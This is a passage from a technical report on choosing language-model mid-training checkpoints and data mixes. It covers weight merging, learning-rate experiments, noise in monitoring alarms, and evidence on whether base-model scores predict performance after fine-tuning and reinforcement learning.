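A developer can also train several models and average their weights. For Olmo 3 32B, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice on the same mix with different random seeds, then merged the results:

| Domain | First run | Second run | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.8 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Code | 38.4 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| STEM multiple choice | 74.6 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Other multiple choice | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
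| Generative question answering | 78.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

The merged model beat both runs in every domain, and in mathematics it scored 2.9 and 4.3 points higher. (The text of the Olmo 3 report gives the second gain as 1.6, which doesn't match its own scores.) Merging takes almost no computation, but the second run doubles the computation needed for mid-training, so the fair comparison would be a single run of 200 billion tokens. Merging did not bring similar gains in early experiments with the smaller Olmo 3 model, so the team used a single run for that model.

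Walsh and colleagues trained a model three times on each of six mixes, changing the data order each time, and merged the three runs. They compared each merged model with the best single run on four sets of tests. The merged model did at least as well in 23 of the 24 comparisons, which is impressive because the best of three runs probably had some luck. In the other comparison, the merged model scored 43.0 on the GSM8K sample and the best single run scored 60.5, a difference of 35 questions. Walsh and colleagues describe merging as consistently equal or better and don't discuss this result. Developers should therefore test a merged model as thoroughly as any other candidate.

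Merging might also help balance domains. A developer could train one model on the question-answering mix and another on the mathematics-and-code mix, average them in different proportions and test each combination without further training. The results above are not evidence that this would work, because Ettinger and colleagues merged runs that used identical data. OLMo 2 13B comes slightly closer by combining three runs of 100 billion tokens, in which mathematics made up 17.5% of the data, with one run of 300 billion tokens, in which it made up 10.8%. Walsh and colleagues found this better than merging only the three shorter runs.

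### Learning rates and the length of a run

Developers can also use scores to choose training settings. Wang and colleagues, for example, used RULER to pick a learning rate for long-context training. Walsh and colleagues studied how the peak learning rate in pre-training affects the model after annealing. They trained a model at four peak rates for 300 billion tokens, then lowered each rate to zero over another 50 billion.

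During pre-training, the higher learning rates gave a lower loss at first, but the lower rates eventually overtook them. For the two lowest rates, this happened well after 200 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have given the wrong ranking. After annealing, the advantage almost disappeared. The lowest rate scored 62.5 on a set of nine multiple-choice tests, and the other three scored between 63.6 and 64.1. When the team compared two of the rates again after two trillion tokens of pre-training and a further 100 billion tokens of high-quality data, the scores were 73.8 and 73.9. The higher rate led by 2.8 points on GSM8K, but Walsh and colleagues consider this too uncertain to rely on. A developer who chose a rate by its loss before annealing would have been choosing between models that ended up about equally good.

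Scores are less useful for deciding when to stop a mid-training run. The learning rate usually falls to zero over a length fixed in advance, so a model stopped halfway has not finished annealing. Developers therefore choose the length by comparing complete runs. In the experiment with 300 billion tokens of pre-training, annealing over 100 billion tokens instead of 50 billion improved the average score by 0.4 to 0.7 points at the three higher learning rates.

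Results from the open model Marin 8B suggest that extra training can bring little benefit after a large initial gain. Ettinger and colleagues tested late checkpoints at 12.4 and 12.7 trillion tokens. Between them, no domain average rose by more than 0.5 points, and mathematics fell from 40.5 to 39.4. These scores alone gave little reason to continue, although the additional training may have served a purpose that the suite doesn't measure.

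### Catching a faulty run

While a run is in progress, scores are used for the simpler purpose of checking whether something is going wrong. Ociepa and colleagues tested checkpoints of their Polish model on separate computers so that the tests did not slow the training. The model went through its 198 billion tokens of data twice, and regular testing allowed the team to detect a problem before the end of a full pass, which saved a lot of computing time. Comparing the Polish and English scores could also suggest a cause, since a fall in English alone would point to forgetting, while a fall in both languages would point to a more general fault in the data or the training.

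Noise makes automatic alarms difficult. Suppose a developer watches 43 tests and investigates whenever a score falls more than two standard deviations below its usual level. If the noise follows a normal distribution, each test will raise a false alarm about 2.3% of the time, or roughly one per checkpoint across all 43 tests. Requiring the same test to fall at two successive checkpoints reduces this to about one false alarm every 45 checkpoints, provided that the noise at the two is independent. This delays the alarm by one checkpoint, which is usually acceptable unless checkpoints are far apart and the damage is hard to reverse.

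Some developers also have safety commitments that give them reason to test unfinished models. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones. Companies that sign it commit to running "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they choose and justify, such as an amount of training compute or a stage of development. These tests can be automated, and worrying results call for a deeper assessment. The chapter doesn't specifically require a test during mid-training, and it deals with dangerous capabilities, not the choice of data. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, requires safeguards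 during development if an unfinished model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, which OpenAI could hardly establish without testing the model before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that risk assessment "may take place" during development.

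## Whether a checkpoint's scores predict the finished model

Developers choose the checkpoint with the best scores because they expect it to become the best finished model. A benchmark has predictive validity to the extent that, when two checkpoints from one pipeline go through the same post-training, the one that scored higher becomes the better finished model. One measure of this is the share of checkpoint pairs whose finished models rank in the same order as the checkpoints' scores.

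As with APTBench, a correlation across unrelated models is much weaker evidence. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) presents RuDE, a test of how much base models will gain from post-training. To check it, the researchers ran reinforcement learning (RL) on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-4B, and the models' final ranking broadly matched their RuDE scores. But three models provide only a coarse check, and these differ in size or generation as well as in training data.

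Predictive validity concerns how well a checkpoint's scores predict the finished model's score, not its gain from post-training. If checkpoint A rises from 40 to 60 in post-training and checkpoint B from 30 to 55, B gains more but A is the better choice. Gains are also harder to predict. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tried to predict which problems a model would get better at. The best signal from the base model correlated with these gains at only 0.28 for one base model and 0.16 for another. The gains of an earlier post-trained version of the same base model were better predictors (0.37 and 0.28), but a new mid-training checkpoint has no such version.

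### Three premises

A developer who chooses by base scores relies on three premises:

1. The scores reflect lasting ability, not the form of the test.
2. Post-training keeps the checkpoints in the same order.
3. The benchmarks cover the abilities that matter later.

The first premise fails for agent benchmarks. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) ran six base models directly on SWE-bench Verified. Five solved no tasks. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved 20.2%, more plausibly because it was familiar with agent-style text than because it was better at coding. After post-training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came fourth with 69.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had started at zero, came first with 80.6%.

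*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) provides some evidence for the second premise. It ran RL on checkpoints from different points in pre-training and found that, on mathematics problems, those with a higher pass@k generally also had a higher pass@k after RL. But the checkpoints differed greatly in how much training they had received, which made them easier to rank than two models trained for the same length on different candidate mixes.

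### What *PRISM* found after reinforcement learning

*PRISM* tests all three premises. In this study, IBM researchers mid-trained seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens each. The ICML 2026 conference abstract covers four of the models and reports gains of 17 to 30 points in mathematics and 6 to 10 in code. The scores in the full paper imply larger gains in mathematics for the same four models, 34 to 41 points, and about the same gains in code. According to the abstract, RL then added another 3 to 8 points in mathematics and code, and 17 to 20 on the science test GPQA-Diamond.

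RL was much less effective without mid-training. Granite 3.3 8B scored about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 in code and 5 in science when RL started from the base model. Three of the four base models that went straight to RL stayed near zero on AIME. These comparisons don't use equal compute, since the mid-trained models were trained on 27 billion more tokens. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* describes the advantage over RL alone as 29 to 42 points, but in the paper those numbers are the final average scores.

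Evidence that mid-training helps is not enough to show that base scores can identify the best mid-training mix. The useful comparison for that is between a mix with mathematics and code and one that also included science. The table shows three models before and after RL on the same mathematics and code problems. The average weights mathematics, code and science equally.

| Model and mid-training mix | Mathematics, before → after | Science, before → after | Average, before → after |
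|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without science | 38.0 → 42.6 | 19.5 → 23.1 | 21.3 → 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with science | 36.4 → 39.8 | 21.0 → 34.0 | 21.1 → 28.8 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, without science | 45.0 → 53.2 | 19.0 → 35.5 | 24.9 → 36.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B, with science | 48.8 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 52.9 | 29.5 → 41.8 |
| Mistral 7B, without science | 29.3 → 48.6 | 16.0 → 29.1 | 18.5 → 31.5 |
| Mistral 7B, with science | 41.3 → 48.3 | 24.1 → 40.9 | 25.1 → 35.1 |

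For Llama, the mix without science data had a slightly higher average than the mix with it before RL, but finished 2.9 points behind. The whole reversal came from the science test, GPQA-Diamond, where the gap grew from 1.5 points to 11.0. Its questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and both Llama checkpoints scored below that before RL. The test could not measure what the model had learned from the science data until RL had made the model better at answering.

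Mistral's mathematics scores show the opposite problem. The mix with science led by 12.0 points before RL, a large and statistically clear difference, but the two mixes were level afterwards. For a developer who cared only about mathematics, the choice of mix would not have affected the finished model. Smaller gaps in the table mean little, because the researchers report the best step of each RL run, which favours lucky results.

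*PRISM* also contains a case in which the measured effect of mid-training depends on how the test was run. On 200 problems from MATH-500, Nemotron-H 8B's score fell from 66.6% to 61.6% after mid-training, then rose to 83.0% after RL. The first two scores alone would suggest that mid-training had failed. The researchers suggest that mid-training taught long reasoning that interfered with shorter methods that already worked. Yet in their main comparison, mid-training raised the model's MATH-500 score from 49.5 to 76.6. The base model's two scores differ by 17 points, too much for the choice of problems to explain, so the prompt or another setting probably caused much of the disagreement.

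### Checkpoints that change places

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*OctoThinker*, 2025) investigated why RL worked so much better on Qwen models than on Llama models. When they ran RL on Llama 3.2 3B, it often began its output with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit. They mid-trained the model on mathematical web pages and ran RL on checkpoints from three points in that run. The checkpoints after 70 and 100 billion tokens had similar base scores, but the later one did better after RL. A developer who looked only at base scores might therefore have stopped mid-training at 70 billion tokens and missed this improvement.

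For the final models, they mid-trained Llama for 200 billion tokens and then trained three branches for another 20 billion, with long worked solutions, short ones or both. These are the base scores of the branches with three billion parameters:

| Branch | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average of four main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long solutions | 56.1 | 25.8 | 23.5 |
| Short solutions | 63.3 | 31.4 | 25.5 |
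| Both | 64.4 | 30.8 | 27.3 |

Before RL, the long branch had the lowest average of the three, but after RL it was marginally the best. The few-shot prompts may have put it at a disadvantage before RL by steering it towards short solutions. With one billion parameters, the long branch also had the lowest average before RL but finished slightly behind the others, so the earlier score roughly predicted the outcome only at this size.

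Scores after SFT can mislead too. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, fine-tuned the same models in many different ways and then ran RL on each version. Eight passes through the SFT data gave better SFT scores than two, but worse results after RL. Training on only the shortest solutions raised SFT scores quickly but led to a weaker final model. In one set of Llama models, SFT scores explained 43% of the variation in final scores.

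A likely reason is that the model's answers become less varied. The RL method in these experiments compares several attempts at each problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A model trained on the same solutions eight times tends to write nearly the same answer at every attempt, which can raise pass@1 but leaves fewer problems that RL can learn from.

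*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports an extreme case, a correlation of −0.75 between pass@1 before RL and pass@10 after it. The checkpoint that scored highest before RL finished worst. But the pass@1 scores ranged only from 15.1% to 18.7%, and pass@10 itself rewards varied attempts. The result is good evidence that repeated SFT can reduce the variety of a model's answers, but weaker evidence that a large lead in pass@1 would reverse.

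### Simple skills that later training builds on

The third premise is hard to test with ordinary models because nobody knows exactly what they have learned. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training models with only 100 million parameters on generated word problems. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

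In one experiment, the pre-training data included problems of up to 20 arithmetic operations in one kind of story, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in another. RL then used both kinds of story. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, the model did not learn to solve harder problems of that kind. With 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. Before RL, both models might well have scored zero on a test of the hardest problems, whereas a test of the simplest ones would probably have shown a difference between them. Developers should therefore test the simple skills that RL will combine, as well as the difficult tasks they eventually want the model to do.

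The best checkpoint can also depend on how much RL will follow. Zhang and colleagues took models pre-trained on problems with up to ten operations and divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL in different ways. Spending a fifth of the compute on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but spending four fifths worked better on problems with 15 to 20. At equal compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The size of these effects may not carry over to large models trained on ordinary text.

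### A quick round of fine-tuning

Developers can test the premises directly by post-training each candidate briefly. Ettinger and colleagues did this after their integration tests, fine-tuning each model and running the benchmarks for finished models:

| Mid-training mix | Average on base tests | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 49.7 | 35.2 |
| Round 3 | 50.7 | 35.3 |
| Round 5 | 53.1 | 37.3 |

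From round 1 to round 3, the base average rose by 1.0 point, while the average after SFT rose by 0.1, which could easily be noise. From round 3 to round 5, they rose by 2.4 and 2.0 points. The two averages use different benchmarks, so their gains are not directly comparable. The three mixes ranked in the same order before and after SFT, but this would happen by chance one time in six.

The improvement between rounds 1 and 3 hardly carried over, possibly because the largest gain in any domain was 3.5 points in code infilling, which the suite for finished models doesn't test. Between rounds 3 and 5, the largest gain was in mathematics, which that suite does test. The check covered models only up to SFT, whereas the finished Olmo 3 reasoning models also had preference training and RL.

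Quick SFT removes many failures of format, but a short course can favour a checkpoint that learns fast at first. *No Second Run* (2026) found that, for most models, scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the amount of SFT:

score after N steps = score after N₀ steps + a × log₂(N ÷ N₀)

Here N₀ is the length of the shortest course tested, and a is the gain each time the length doubles. Suppose checkpoint A scores 50 after 1,000 steps and gains 3 points per doubling, while checkpoint B scores 44 and gains 5. Both score 59 after 8,000 steps, and B leads by 64 to 62 after 16,000. Testing each checkpoint at two or more lengths would reveal this, although noise in the scores makes the slopes uncertain. *No Second Run* compares different base models and leaves checkpoints from a single run to future work.

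Even a quick round of SFT can take a lot of compute. Singhal and colleagues use 33 billion tokens for a quick check, a third as many as Olmo 3's entire mid-training.

### A short reinforcement learning run

A short RL run can show whether a lead after SFT survives. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, one with 100 billion tokens of mid-training and one without, then ran 20 steps of RL on each. On SWE-bench Verified, the mid-trained model led by 63.2 to 61.2 before RL and by 63.0 to 60.4 after it. Because there was only one run per model and RL improved neither score, this shows only that the lead did not disappear within 20 steps.

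Twenty steps of RL are too few to compare how much two checkpoints can gain from it. In the *OctoThinker* experiments, Wang and colleagues added a little instruction data to mid-training, and the benefit appeared only after 150 to 200 steps of RL. Some models trained on long solutions improved at first and then collapsed, so a short run would have made them look better than they were. In *PRISM*, most of the change in the weights came in the first 200 to 400 steps, which suggests that a useful trial needs at least a few hundred steps.

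*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proposes scoring a model by how many steps of RL it completes before it settles on wrong answers. The training rewards whichever answer most of the model's own attempts agree on, without using correct answers. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary RL, and the test needed less than a fifth of the compute. But this result, too, comes from comparing different models, seven in three families.

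### Pass@k as a measure of headroom

The gap between pass@1 and pass@k for a large k roughly estimates how much a model could improve if RL makes it reliable on problems it already solves occasionally. Kang and colleagues tested pass@64 as a predictor of final performance in four comparisons, two that varied the length and amount of SFT and two that varied the choice of SFT data. The rank correlation with final performance was 0.69 to 0.78 for pass@1 after SFT and 0.92 to 0.98 for pass@64. Loss on held-out SFT examples worked almost as well when all models trained on the same kind of data, but it can't fairly compare models trained on different datasets, and mid-training teams usually need that comparison.

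Estimating pass@64 took 256 attempts per problem, or 128,000 solutions per checkpoint on MATH-500. That is a lot for a test but far less computation than an RL run, which took up to five days. The method requires problems of suitable difficulty with answers that a script can check. In the study of repeated SFT, pass@64 ranged only from 89.7% to 93.2%, so it hardly separated the checkpoints. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their variety, was more informative. Its correlation with the final result was 0.69 when measured before RL and 0.82 when measured after ten RL steps.

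Kang and colleagues measured pass@64 on models that had already been through SFT. A mid-training checkpoint may fail all 64 attempts because it writes its answers in the wrong format, so measuring pass@k after a quick round of SFT is safer. To save compute, a team could use base scores to discard clearly weak mixes, compare the rest by pass@k after SFT, and keep longer RL runs for the final two or three.

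### When the recipe favours one checkpoint

The same post-training recipe may suit one checkpoint better than another. *PRISM* chose its RL problems using a mid-trained Granite model, and one set kept only mathematics problems that the model solved in exactly one of 16 attempts. It used the same problems for base models. If a model has a one-in-16 chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts will include a success 64% of the time. If a base model's chance is one in 1,000, that falls to 1.6%, and RL will rarely have anything to reward. Some of the advantage of mid-training in *PRISM* may therefore come from the choice of problems. *PRISM* acknowledges that choosing problems separately for each model would probably give better results.

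*OctoThinker* shows how much the RL recipe can matter. After mid-training on long solutions, RL with a simple prompt became unstable. A more detailed prompt and a length limit raised in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens kept it stable for 400 steps. A developer who had tested this data only with the original recipe might have rejected it.

A team that has fixed its post-training recipe can test checkpoints with a short version of it, as with agent models. If the recipe is still open, the team can tune it separately for each checkpoint, with the same amount of tuning for each. For example, it can try the same three learning rates on every checkpoint and choose problems that the checkpoint solves in some but not all of 16 attempts. This multiplies the number of runs, and taking the best of several runs favours lucky results, so the team should rerun each checkpoint's best set-up before comparing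 checkpoints.
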